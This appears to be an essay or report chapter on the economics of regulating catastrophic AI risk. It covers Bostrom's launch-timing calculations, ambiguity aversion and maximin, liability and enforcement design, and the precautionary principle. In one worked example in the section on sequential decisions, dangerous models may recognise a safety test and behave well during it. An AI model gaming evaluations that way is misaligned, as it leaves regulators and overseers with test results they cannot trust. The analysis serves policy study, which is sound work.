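He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If a successful launch kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years on average. Launching immediately raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that the AI kills everyone. By this test, people should accept any risk below about 97 per cent.

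That comparison leaves out the possibility of launching later, when the AI may be safer. Bostrom therefore models safety research that gradually lowers the risk. He assumes people have 40 years left to live on average, so 2.5 per cent die each year. If the risk from AI is 20 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by about 2 percentage points. If the risk is 2 per cent, even removing it completely wouldn't justify a year's delay.

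The death rate in these calculations is too high for short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 per cent of the world's population. At that rate, a one-year delay that removed a 2 per cent risk would save more of the people now alive than would die because of it. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so Bostrom's figure is more reasonable for delays of several decades.

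In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best delay is no more than a few years. The main exceptions combine a very high initial risk with slow progress on safety. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he often favours developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He also models safety tests and finds that a fixed launch date is worse than one that depends on the results. This supports giving a regulator power to extend a pause when a system fails a test.

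Bostrom counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. Counting future generations could justify much longer delays, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while ordinary deaths during a delay wouldn't. He also recognises that people may not value their thousandth year as highly as their next one, and that the old and ill have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy.

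In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the calculation isolates one consideration, which could form part of a fuller view. That defence is fair, but a regulator shouldn't mistake the 97 per cent figure for an acceptable level of risk.

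In Bostrom's model, a delay is justified only if it improves safety enough to outweigh the harm of waiting. Using his 2.5 per cent death rate, people alive today should accept a delay of nearly five years to halve a 20 per cent risk. Gan (2026) estimates in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a laboratory devoting all its computing power to safety research could halve the risk in 2.9 months. But Gan bases that rate, like the paper's other estimates, on risk judgments rather than measurement. If safety research were a twentieth as productive, halving the risk would take almost five years.

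Slowing development without doing more safety research may increase the danger. Gan distinguishes the risk of operating a model, which accumulates each month, from the risk of creating a more capable one. Spreading the same advances over more months adds to the operating risk and leaves the creation risk unchanged.

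## What changes when the probabilities are unknown?

Most of the calculations so far use a single number for each risk, even where that number is a guess. Suppose a regulator has two estimates of the chance of catastrophe, one fifty times the other, and little reason to trust either. It can average them and use the result in the same calculations. Many economists think it could reasonably decide without averaging them, and their argument starts with bets on coloured balls.

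### Ellsberg's urns

Weisbach's *Introduction* (2015) to a journal issue on legal decisions under deep uncertainty describes an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls that are red or black in unknown proportions. A player chooses an urn, draws a ball, and wins $10 if it is black. Many people choose the first urn, and they choose it again when red wins instead.

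No single set of probabilities can explain both choices. The first implies that the chance of drawing black from the second urn is below one half, and the second implies the same about red, but the two chances must add up to one.

Another version uses a single urn with 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black, which has a known chance of one third, than on red. But they would rather bet on "red or yellow", which has a known chance of two thirds, than on "black or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets reverses their preference. This violates the sure-thing principle, a basic rule of the standard theory of choice, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. Under that principle, an outcome that is the same whichever option you pick should not affect your choice.

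Ellsberg denied that these people were making a mistake. Some thoughtful people, including Savage, kept to their choices even after he explained the conflict to them. Economists call this preference for better-known odds ambiguity aversion. A regulator who shared it would accept a somewhat higher expected loss to get those odds.

### Three formulas

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known formula in 1989. The decision-maker lists all the probability estimates that they can't rule out, and calls this set C. For each option f, they work out the expected utility under every estimate P in the set, where utility u measures how good an outcome is. They then score the option by the lowest result:

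V(f) = the minimum of E_P[u(f)] over all P in C

The best option is the one with the highest score. This is maximin applied to a set of probability estimates.

A weighted variant, which goes back to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, also counts the most favourable estimate:

V(f) = α × (minimum of E_P[u(f)]) + (1 − α) × (maximum of E_P[u(f)])

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. When α is 1, the formula is the same as Gilboa and Schmeidler's. A lower α suits someone who also worries about missing a good outcome.

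Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a third formula in 2005, the smooth model. It uses every estimate and gives each one a weight, μ(P), for how plausible it seems:

V(f) = the sum of μ(P) × φ(E_P[u(f)]) over all P

The function φ rises with expected utility but flattens out, so a fall from bad to worse matters more than an equal fall from excellent to good. If φ is a straight line, the decision-maker averages the estimates. The more φ bends, the more the pessimistic estimates count. Franzoni (2015), in *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity*, notes that someone with infinite ambiguity aversion acts as if the highest estimate of the probability of harm were true, as under maximin. The smooth model usefully separates how uncertain people are, which μ describes, from how much they dislike that uncertainty, which φ describes.

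### Lax or strict enforcement

The formulas can give different answers about how strictly to enforce a rule. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and the regulator has a low and a high estimate of its probability. Strict enforcement reduces the probability under both estimates but costs 10.

| | Lax enforcement | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe, low estimate | 0.1% | 0.05% |
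| Probability of catastrophe, high estimate | 5% | 1% |
| Total expected cost, low estimate | 1 | 10.5 |
| Total expected cost, high estimate | 50 | 20 |
| Average, with 90% weight on the low estimates | 5.9 | 11.45 |

A regulator who minimises the average cost chooses lax enforcement. A maximin regulator compares 50 with 20 and chooses strict enforcement.

In the weighted variant, where α is the weight on the worst case, lax enforcement has an expected cost of 1 + 49α and strict enforcement has one of 10.5 + 9.5α. Strict enforcement is therefore better when α is above about 0.24.

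For the smooth model, one simple choice of φ squares the expected cost under each estimate before averaging. Lax enforcement then averages 250.9 and strict enforcement averages 139.2. Taking square roots, the regulator treats lax enforcement like a sure cost of 15.8 and strict enforcement like a sure cost of 11.8, so it chooses strict enforcement.

Tokson's version of maximin, which compares outcomes instead of expected outcomes, strangely favors lax enforcement here. The catastrophe remains possible under both policies, so the worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 with lax enforcement and 1,010 with strict enforcement.

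With only two estimates, giving the worst case 24 per cent of the weight has the same effect as believing the high estimate has a 24 per cent chance of being right. An ordinary regulator who gave the high estimate a 25 per cent chance of being right would also choose strict enforcement. Some disputes that seem to be about how to make decisions may therefore be about how much to trust the high estimate.

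Maximin also depends heavily on which estimates the regulator includes. With the two estimates above, a maximin regulator would pay up to 40 for strict enforcement, while a regulator who averages them would pay only up to 4.45. If another expert put the probability at 20 per cent under lax enforcement and 4 per cent under strict, the maximin regulator would pay up to 160, however implausible those figures were. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ so much that the choice of whose to include could decide the policy.

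Maximin doesn't always favour strict rules either. Strict enforcement might have an extra cost of anything from 0 to 50, perhaps because it delays useful medicines or holds back tools that would make AI safer. Its worst expected cost would then rise from 20 to 70, and the maximin regulator would prefer lax enforcement, whose worst expected cost is 50. If the extra cost could be at most 30, the two policies would have the same worst expected cost.

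### Safer but less predictable measures

Franzoni finds a similar reversal in liability law. He studies harms such as those from asbestos, where scientists may not know how likely a product is to injure someone. In his model, people who dislike uncertainty bear a cost in addition to the expected loss:

½ρσ²h² + ½θτ²h²

Here h is the loss. The first term is the cost of risk, where ρ measures risk aversion, σ² equals p(1 − p), and p is the average estimate of the probability of harm. The second term is the cost of ambiguity, where θ measures ambiguity aversion and τ² is the variance of the estimates around their average. A court that sets a standard of care should raise it until another dollar spent on care reduces the sum of expected harm and these two costs by only one dollar.

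More care reduces p and, as long as p is below one half, also reduces the cost of risk. But more care can narrow or widen the range of estimates. Franzoni therefore finds that greater ambiguity aversion among victims justifies a higher standard of care if and only if more care narrows the range.

In the enforcement example, strict enforcement at first narrowed the range of expected costs from 49 to 9.5, so ambiguity aversion favoured it. The uncertain extra cost widened the range under strict enforcement to 59.5, more than under lax enforcement.

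Franzoni's own result concerns uncertainty about how well a precaution works. Suppose a regulator must require one of two safeguards that cost the same, and the possible loss is again 1,000. A proven safeguard leaves a 0.6 per cent chance of harm. A new one leaves a chance of either 0.1 or 0.9 per cent, and both seem equally likely. The new safeguard is better on average, with an expected loss of 5 instead of 6. But its expected loss could be as high as 9, so a maximin regulator requires the proven one. The smooth model with squared costs also favours the proven safeguard, treating it as equivalent to a certain loss of 6, compared with 6.4 for the new one.

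For AI, this may be a reason to favor limits on what an agent can access over training meant to give it better aims. Engineers can probably predict the effect of the limits more accurately, even if the training would work better on average. But a regulator who always reasons this way will be slow to adopt new safeguards, and there may be no proven safeguards for the most capable models.

Franzoni's formula is an approximation that works best for small losses. It is useful for showing whether ambiguity aversion should raise or lower a standard, but a regulator shouldn't use it to calculate how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe.

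### Who should bear the uncertainty?

Under strict liability the company bears the uncertainty, whereas under negligence the victims bear it if the company meets the standard of care. Franzoni finds strict liability better if the company dislikes uncertainty less than the victims do or can estimate the danger more precisely. A large manufacturer will often have both advantages, and may find it easier to buy insurance.

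Strict liability can still be better when both sides dislike uncertainty equally, because courts can divide the loss. In Franzoni's formula, the cost of uncertainty rises with the square of the loss, so splitting a loss evenly between two similar parties leaves each with a quarter of the original uncertainty cost and halves the total. He therefore recommends damages somewhat below the full harm whenever the company dislikes uncertainty at all.

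That advice conflicts with Weil's proposal for punitive damages. But Franzoni assumes the company always has to pay, so his model leaves out the catastrophes Weil has in mind.

The same arithmetic favours negligence when there are many victims. If one company bears a $100 million loss, the uncertainty cost is a thousand times greater than if 1,000 equally averse victims lose $100,000 each. This argument works well for minor harms, such as many small losses from a faulty chatbot, but is of little use for a catastrophe, in which each victim may lose everything. If the developer went bankrupt, victims would also bear most of the loss under either rule.

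Joshua Teitelbaum reached a conclusion more favourable to the negligence rule in 2007. As Franzoni describes his model, a company that lacks confidence in its estimate of the danger averages it with the best outcome, no accident, and the worst, an accident. An optimistic company gives more weight to the best outcome, and a pessimistic one gives more weight to the worst. Either way, the company tends to choose the wrong level of care. Teitelbaum assumes that the courts don't make this error, so they can correct the company's choice by setting a standard of care.

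Under strict liability, the company must decide exactly how much care to take, so any misjudgment changes its behaviour. Under negligence, it only has to decide whether to meet the standard. If meeting the standard costs $10 million and falling short would bring an expected liability of $30 million, the company will comply even if it underestimates that liability as $15 million.

Teitelbaum treats ambiguity aversion as close to an error of perception and thinks the law should limit the damage it does. Franzoni considers it a reasonable doubt about one's own estimates, and a real burden that the law should place on whoever can bear it most easily. Teitelbaum's assumption about the courts seems doubtful for AI, where judges and regulators are likely to be at least as unsure of the danger as developers are.

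Uncertain liability might also make companies too careful. In *Does Ambiguity Matter for Ex Ante Regulation and Ex Post Liability?*, Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo model a manager who doesn't know how much a court will make the company pay. In one of their examples, a precaution level of x costs x², and the damage is either 1/x or 50/x with equal probability. A risk-neutral manager who expects to pay for all the damage chooses a precaution level of 2.34, which is also best for society. A manager who planned only for the worse case would choose 2.92 and spend 57 per cent more on precaution.

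They recommend lower penalties or clearer laws to prevent this waste. Earlier work by Charles Kolstad and co-authors found, conversely, that greater uncertainty about liability leads companies to take less care. Whether companies take more or less care depends on their managers' attitudes, which courts can't observe. A developer that can pay for only 5 per cent of the damage from a catastrophe is unlikely to take too much care, so a nervous manager might be an advantage.

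### When companies don't know the odds of being caught

A developer deciding whether to skip a safeguard may know the maximum fine but not the chance of detection. In *Public law enforcement under ambiguity*, Chopard and Obidzinski (2021) adapt Becker's model to potential offenders who have only a vague idea of their chance of being caught and convicted, and who may be optimistic or pessimistic about it. The expected fine that guides their decisions therefore differs from the true one. Chopard and Obidzinski examine how this changes the best fine and the best amount to spend on detection, and test their conclusions under three definitions of social welfare.

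In the safeguard example, a $500 million fine with an 8 per cent chance of detection was just enough to deter a developer from saving $40 million. Suppose instead that the developer estimates the chance of detection by giving half the weight to the true figure and half to a hunch, which is zero for an optimist and 100 per cent for a pessimist.

| Developer | Chance of detection it acts on | Expected fine it acts on | Decision |
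|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 8% | $40 million | Complies, but only just |
| Optimist | 4% | $20 million | Violates |
| Pessimist | 54% | $270 million | Complies |

To deter the optimist, the regulator would have to double either the detection probability or the fine. It could deter the pessimist without hiring any inspectors. Both respond less to a change in enforcement than a well-informed developer does. One more percentage point of detection adds $5 million to the well-informed developer's expected fine but only $2.5 million to the expected fine that the other two act on.

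The regulator can also decide how much to reveal about its enforcement. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Sophisticated and Naive Offenders* (2018) distinguishes sophisticated offenders, who always know the level of enforcement, from naive ones, who rely on their own impressions unless the authority publishes it. Publishing the level therefore seems to increase deterrence if naive offenders underestimate enforcement and reduce deterrence if they overestimate it.

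Even if companies had no bias, vagueness could deter those that dislike ambiguity but encourage violations by those that like it. In *Ambiguity about Audit Probability, Tax Compliance, and Taxpayer Welfare*, Snow and Warren show that when the chance of an audit becomes less certain, ambiguity-averse taxpayers report more of their income and ambiguity lovers report less. The tax authority can't tell the two groups apart, so Snow and Warren doubt that it should try to keep taxpayers uncertain about audits.

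### Does vague enforcement deter?

Salmon and Shniderman (2019), in *Ambiguity in criminal punishment*, tested this in an experiment framed as a decision about paying tax. Participants who knew the probability of punishment responded to changes in it much as the standard model predicts, while those who didn't know it barely responded when it changed. They found at best weak evidence of ambiguity aversion, and therefore little support for the idea that an enforcer could exploit it.

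Calford and DeAngelo, in *Ambiguity and enforcement*, let participants play the enforcer as well. They recruited 182 students at Purdue University to play a game that represents a speed trap, though they didn't mention police or driving to the participants. An officer divides monitoring between two roads. A driver can then speed on either road or obey the limit. The driver always knows the total amount of monitoring, but in some rounds doesn't know how the officer has divided it. In other rounds, the officer chooses whether to reveal the division. Calford and DeAngelo paid officers for preventing speeding in some rounds and for catching speeders in others.

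In theory, an officer who wants to prevent speeding should hide the division from drivers who dislike uncertainty and reveal it to drivers who like it. An officer who earns money from fines should do the reverse, to encourage more speeding.

Speeding and obeying paid the same on average when the less monitored road had 40 per cent monitoring, or 80 per cent in total if the officer split it evenly between the two roads. When drivers could see the split, most chose the option that paid more. When they couldn't, their behaviour depended less on the amount of monitoring. Compared with a similar visible level of monitoring, hiding the split made drivers obey more often when the total was below 80 per cent and speed more often when it was above.

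Officers who wanted to prevent speeding therefore needed more monitoring when they hid the division. Officers paid for prevention and officers paid for catching speeders both earned more by revealing it, and most learned to do so. The first group revealed it in 74 per cent of rounds, and the second in about two thirds.

Calford and DeAngelo offer two explanations for the drivers' behaviour. Some drivers may like uncertainty while others dislike it. Or the same drivers may dislike uncertainty when they expect to gain from speeding and seek it when they expect to lose, as people often do with ordinary gambles.

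Both experiments suggest that vagueness makes people less sensitive to the real level of enforcement. That could help a regulator with too few inspectors, but a regulator with enough would waste some of its effort. A weak regulator may also find it hard to stay vague. Calford and DeAngelo gave the officer two roads because hiding the level of monitoring on a single road wouldn't work. An officer with strong monitoring would gain by revealing it, so drivers would infer from silence that monitoring was weak. AI developers could draw the same conclusion about a regulator that refused to say how many audits it performs.

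An AI regulator could instead publish the number of inspections and keep their targets secret. This is close to the version with a hidden division, but the reason for secrecy is different. If developers knew which laboratories inspectors would visit, the others could cut corners without being caught. In the experiment, a driver who learned the division could speed on the less monitored road, yet revealing an even division still deterred more speeding than hiding it. A regulator could do the equivalent by announcing that every laboratory has the same chance of an inspection, without announcing the dates.

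Vagueness about the size of the fine may deter more than vagueness about detection. *The Framing of Information and Effective Enforcement Mechanisms* reports an experiment in which people could gain by lying but risked a range of fines. Telling them only the minimum or maximum fine deterred lying more than telling them the exact chance of each fine, and the minimum worked better than the maximum. The AI laws of the EU, California and New York publish maximum fines. On this evidence, a published minimum might deter more, although a company's lawyers may be harder to influence than participants in an experiment.

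Results depend on who takes part in the experiment. Choo, Fonseca and Myles (2014) compared 200 students, 200 employees whose tax goes through a third party, and 120 self-employed taxpayers. Students complied least and responded most to changes in the rules, particularly to an unknown audit probability. Experiments on students may therefore exaggerate the effect of vague enforcement. None of these studies tested companies that face the same regulator for years and can pay experts to estimate its habits.

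### Should a regulator dislike ambiguity?

A public body might still use maximin in its own decisions. One objection is that the body would then turn down obviously good opportunities. Weisbach describes a coin that lands heads with a probability between 40 and 60 per cent. One bet costs $50 and pays $110 on heads, and another costs $50 and pays $110 on tails. Whatever the true probability, at least one bet is profitable on average. But each could have an expected loss of $6, so a maximin player would refuse either one if offered it alone.

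Gilboa and Schmeidler accept this result in order to avoid very bad outcomes. The player could also do better by considering the bets together, because buying both costs $100 and pays $110 for certain. A maximin regulator should likewise assess its safeguards as a package, since one may work exactly when another fails.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, make a more fundamental objection. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if people don't regret it after someone explains its consequences. Ellsberg's players seemed to pass when they made a single choice, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that they would fail if they considered a sequence of choices, because ambiguity aversion can make people abandon their own plans and avoid useful information.

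Suppose, for example, that a regulator knows a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of 100, and withholding the model would cause a loss of 15. Release has an expected loss of 10, so the regulator plans to allow it.

The regulator can first order a safety test, which half of safe models pass. Nobody knows whether dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well during it. If they can, 90 per cent of them pass, but if the test works, only 10 per cent do.

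| Result | Chance of danger if the test works | Chance of danger if models can beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 2.2% | 16.7% |
| Fail | 16.7% | 2.2% |

After either test result, the highest estimate of the danger is 16.7 per cent. A maximin regulator then withholds the model at a cost of 15, because the worst expected cost of release is 16.7. Before the test, it preferred to release the model at an expected cost of 10. If it can foresee that the test will change its decision, it should be willing to pay up to 5 to prevent the test.

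A regulator that doesn't foresee this could do even worse. Suppose it pays 1 for the test, intending to release the model, and then withholds it. The total cost is 16, whereas withholding the model without testing would have cost 15. A regulator that considered the two possibilities equally likely would avoid both problems, because it would still put the danger at 10 per cent after either result, ignore the test and release the model.

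Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed that ambiguity-averse people can keep to their plans if, after receiving information, they drop any estimates that would make them change course. In the release example, a regulator whose model had failed the test would have to stop considering the possibility that the test works. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that people should change their beliefs only in response to facts, not to protect a plan.

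They also show that keeping to a plan can make people care about money they have already spent. In their example, an urn is one third black balls and two thirds red or yellow, in unknown proportions. A player can pay a fee in advance to win 10 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't yellow, the player bets on black or red, also to win 10. A maximin player who keeps to the best plan pays a fee of 3 and later bets on red, but refuses a fee above 3.33 and later bets on black. Once the player knows that the ball isn't yellow, the remaining choice is the same in both cases, so the fee shouldn't affect it.

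### The defenders' reply

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, answers that these results come from a trade-off, not from irrationality. A theory of choice under ambiguity can't have all three of the following properties in full:

- It allows any attitude to ambiguity.
- People carry out the plans they made at the start.
- Each decision depends only on what can still happen.

Standard theory keeps the last two properties by ruling out Ellsberg's choices. Hanany and Klibanoff give up the third property, and Siniscalchi's approach gives up the second. In his view, someone who accepts these consequences after thinking about them has no reason to be embarrassed, and critics are expressing their own tastes.

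Siniscalchi also denies that ambiguity-averse people dislike information in itself. In the release example, the test does harm only because the regulator will react to it in a way it would not choose now. If the regulator could bind itself to the original plan, the test would do no harm, and a more informative test would help. People who appear to avoid information are therefore weighing its value against the value of commitment.

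This reply is stronger for a public body than for an individual, because laws and published procedures can commit it in advance. A regulator could state before a test which results will stop a release. But in this example it would have to promise to release the model even after a failed test, and officials would find that promise hard to keep or defend.

An agency may also have good reasons to consider more than the outcomes that are still possible. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism* (2020) points out that policy makers may care how they reach a decision as well as what results from it, as they do in health care. That could justify keeping to a published procedure after new evidence arrives, but not avoiding the evidence.

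### Whose attitude should count?

An agency might defend ambiguity aversion by arguing that the public shares it. Weisbach reports that the evidence for this is weak. Stefan Trautmann reviewed fifty years of experiments and found that the results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. When the same people faced both of Ellsberg's versions, only about 12 per cent were consistently ambiguity-averse, and more than 60 per cent chose almost at random. The aversion disappeared when people had no reason to fear that others would judge their choices.

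Trautmann also found that people are not averse to ambiguity about unlikely events or losses, and may even prefer it. An AI catastrophe would be a loss and, on most estimates, is unlikely. An agency that copied the public's attitude to ambiguity might therefore enforce less strictly than one that averaged the estimates.

Nabil Al-Najjar argues that agencies shouldn't copy people's aversion to unknown probabilities, because people who hire an agent to make decisions for them don't want the agent to repeat their mistakes. He also thinks that ordinary risk aversion can explain much of what Ellsberg saw, if people treat a single draw like the repeated gambles they meet in everyday life. Suppose a player draws twice from an urn and puts the first ball back. If the urn has equal numbers of red and black balls, the chance of two reds is 25 per cent. If every possible mixture is equally likely, the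 chance is about 33 per cent. The same is true of two blacks. The average result is the same for both urns, but extreme results are more likely with the unknown mixture, so a risk-averse player would choose the known urn.

This explanation suits AI regulation well, because one estimate often guides many decisions. A regulator that approves fifty models based on the same mistaken belief about a safeguard may be wrong about all fifty. It therefore has good reason to give something up for better-known odds, even if it doesn't use maximin or violate the sure-thing principle.

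In other cases, an agency should prefer the unknown odds. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser argue that the US Food and Drug Administration is too reluctant to approve drugs with uncertain effects. Suppose a patient needs two treatments and can choose between an established drug that works half the time and a new drug whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If the new drug works the first time, its estimated success rate rises to two thirds, so the patient takes it again. If it fails, the patient switches to the established one. Starting with the new drug gives 1.08 successes on average, compared with 1 for taking the established drug twice.

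The patient gains because he or she can survive the first failure and still has time to switch. This reasoning, like Gans's argument for learning by using AI, suits products whose failures are small and reversible, but not a release that might cause a catastrophe.

William Brock and Steven Durlauf, who also reject maximin because it violates the sure-thing principle, would have analysts show officials the whole range of possible results without choosing a decision rule for them. Officials would see expected costs of 1 or 50 for the lax policy and 10.5 or 20 for the strict one, and would still have to choose between them. An official who averages the estimates can justify strict enforcement only by giving the high estimate at least a 24 per cent chance of being right, and critics can ask for the evidence behind that figure. An official who uses maximin has to show only that a 5 per cent risk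 can't be ruled out, but a 20 per cent risk may be impossible to rule out too.

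## Is the precautionary principle a sound guide?

Officials who can't rule out a disaster often appeal to the precautionary principle, which West Germany developed in the 1970s in response to problems such as acid rain. It has since spread through environmental law and acquired more than twenty definitions, some of which require very little of a regulator while others would stop almost any new technology.

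### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version of the principle is in the 1992 UN Rio Declaration. Where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". An AI regulator could therefore require developers to protect their models from theft before anyone had proved that a stolen model would help a terrorist. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, does not object to this version and compares it to buying a smoke alarm.

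Even the weak version conflicts with some positions on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think a guess about extinction can't justify restricting people's freedom. They could reply that judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires some idea of the probability, and the declaration doesn't explain how to make that judgment.

The strong version requires proof of safety before an activity goes ahead. Under the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982, people should not proceed with an activity until they fully understand the harm it might do. The Wingspread Declaration, which environmentalists wrote at a meeting in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and applies to any threat to health or the environment, even a minor one.

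No developer could prove that a general-purpose AI model is safe. If testers run 3,000 trials and see no failures, they can only be 95 per cent confident that the model fails less than once in 1,000 uses. A model used a billion times a week could still fail almost a million times in that week.

The EU's AI Act falls between the two versions. Companies must test "high-risk" applications thoroughly before selling them, much as drug companies must test medicines, but they face lighter duties for lower-risk applications. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American think tank AEI, traces this approach back to the precautionary principle in the Maastricht treaty of 1992.

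### How regulation creates risks

Sunstein's main criticism of the strong version is that it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because regulation creates risks too. Slow drug approval protects patients from bad drugs but deprives them of good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal.

Regulation may also cause deaths by making people poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites disputed estimates that one person dies for every $7 million to $50 million that regulation costs. In 2001 the American government was considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as 6 lives annually or more than 100. By those estimates, the cost alone could lead to between 4 and 29 deaths a year. The strong version of the principle would therefore forbid both leaving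 the arsenic in the water and paying to remove it.

The same estimates apply to the AI rule that was worth $340 billion, which would save 34,000 lives on average. Enforcing it and paying for the safeguards would cost $6 billion over the decade, which might lead to 120 to 860 deaths. Read literally, the strong version of the principle would forbid the rule, even though the rule would save about forty times as many people as would die on the highest of these estimates. But if the probability of catastrophe and the rule's effectiveness were both ten times lower than assumed, the rule would save only 340 lives and might do more harm than good.

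Sunstein's criticism refutes the strong version of the precautionary principle, taken literally. It doesn't show that precaution is usually a mistake, because a regulator can compare the risks on each side and choose the smaller one.

Sunstein thinks people miss the contradiction because they notice only some of the risks. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, many people took precautions that involved extra driving, which probably put some of them in more danger. With AI, people may notice a chatbot's part in a teenager's death more readily than the deaths of patients waiting for a drug that AI could have helped design. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so the same habit could also lead people to neglect the largest risk. Sunstein accepts that the principle can be useful in practice when officials would otherwise ignore distant or unlikely dangers.

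### Irreversible and catastrophic harm

Sunstein's 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* proposed two narrower principles. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who know little about a possible irreversible harm should give something up to keep the ability to prevent it later. This principle applies the concept of option value, and would support requiring a developer to keep a new model on its own servers for a year before publishing the weights.

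Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should take special precautions against the worst outcomes. People often underestimate the expected harm from a catastrophe, and politicians tend to delay prevention when voters would pay for it now but benefit much later. The principle also gives weight to the possibility that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is.

Both principles avoid paralysis because regulators still have to consider what a precaution costs. But it is difficult to decide how much extra to pay. If a rule costs $150 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, a regulator could call the extra $50 million a reasonable margin of safety, but could say the same about an extra $500 million.

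### Gardiner's conditions

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recounts the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's attempt to specify when a regulator should ignore the odds and use maximin, which compares only the worst outcomes. Suppose option A brings either $100 or a bullet, option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows the odds. Most people would choose B.

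Gardiner took his conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The worst outcome of the riskier option is unacceptable.
- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.

He added that the threat must be realistic, so a regulator can't ban telephones just because someone imagines they might summon hostile aliens. He thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions. Sunstein considers the crop example badly out of date, which suggests that people can easily be too quick to judge that a new technology meets the conditions.

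### Does AI meet them?

Human extinction is clearly unacceptable, and few people who study AI dismiss it as unrealistic. The condition about probabilities is harder to judge. Sunstein thinks complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can often give a range, such as 1 to 5 per cent. A range can be enough to justify a rule. In one of his examples, a rule costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so the regulator should adopt it without knowing the exact benefit. But experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differ so widely that a regulator can get a useful range only by ignoring some of the experts.

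The condition about gains matters most, and a general ban on AI would fail it. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst outcomes would also eliminate "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. People might care little about extra wealth but still value longer lives, as Jones's model of growth and extinction showed. Someone with an incurable disease, for example, could lose a lot from giving up AI.

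Gardiner's argument also requires the cautious option to guarantee a tolerable minimum. A country that bans AI may still be harmed by a model developed elsewhere. Even a worldwide ban would leave people exposed to pandemics that AI might have helped to stop.

A particular safeguard can meet the condition much more easily. A $40 million safeguard would cost a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion only 0.2 per cent of that revenue, and its customers might notice no difference. Sunstein worries that the case for maximin is trivial in such cases, because everyone would remove a danger of catastrophe if doing so cost almost nothing.

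That seems too dismissive. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports the $40 million safeguard against a $100 billion loss only if the safeguard reduces the probability of that loss by more than 1 in 2,500. Gardiner's argument could support the safeguard as long as the threat is realistic, even if nobody can estimate the reduction. The argument therefore helps to justify cheap safeguards, but it is little use for deciding whether to delay a valuable model for several years.

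### When removing the worst outcome is a mistake

In the 2024 article, Sunstein describes three cases in which removing the worst outcome would be a mistake:

- It would impose high costs or risks.
- It would give up very large benefits.
- It would create new dangers whose probabilities are also unknown.

To show a drawback of maximin, Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability. It also faces other hazards that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90 per cent chance of occurring. Under maximin, the society might spend everything on the first possible catastrophe and have nothing left for a disaster that was almost certain to happen.

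Maximin can sacrifice large potential benefits to avoid a much smaller loss. If a technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million a year compared with a ban, and nobody knows the odds, maximin requires the ban. Sunstein would allow the technology if society could easily bear the $10 million loss. In such cases he may even favour maximax, which means choosing the option with the best possible outcome.

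The danger that precaution will create new risks is especially relevant to AI. If one country stops its most careful developers, less careful ones elsewhere may take the lead. A pause could also delay tools that protect computers from attack. A regulator who uses maximin because the odds of catastrophe are unknown should also consider these effects, since nobody has reliable odds for them either.

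Sunstein nevertheless defends maximin against the common objection that it assumes infinite risk aversion. It would be absurd to reject a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth, with a 0.0001 per cent chance of a terrible outcome, for a poor but slightly safer life, as maximin would require. But Sunstein points out that the objection relies on known probabilities, whereas the case for maximin assumes there are none.

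The economist Milton Friedman denied that such ignorance exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they act on. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, applies this argument to regulators. People who claim they can't put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway still take the train to work, so they must think the chance is small. Similarly, a regulator who does nothing about AI is betting that doing nothing is better than the alternatives.

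Sunstein replies that he could infer probabilities from how his two Labradors behave, but that wouldn't make the dogs well informed about traffic. An implied probability can indeed be worthless as evidence, but Phillips-Robins is right that a regulator can't avoid implying one, and writing it down at least lets other people challenge it.

Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the odds of a genuine catastrophe are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He adds, "if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it." This is a surprisingly relaxed conclusion for an article about the costs of precaution, and it is easier to accept for a $40 million safeguard than for a ban on a medical technology.

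### Risks of ruin

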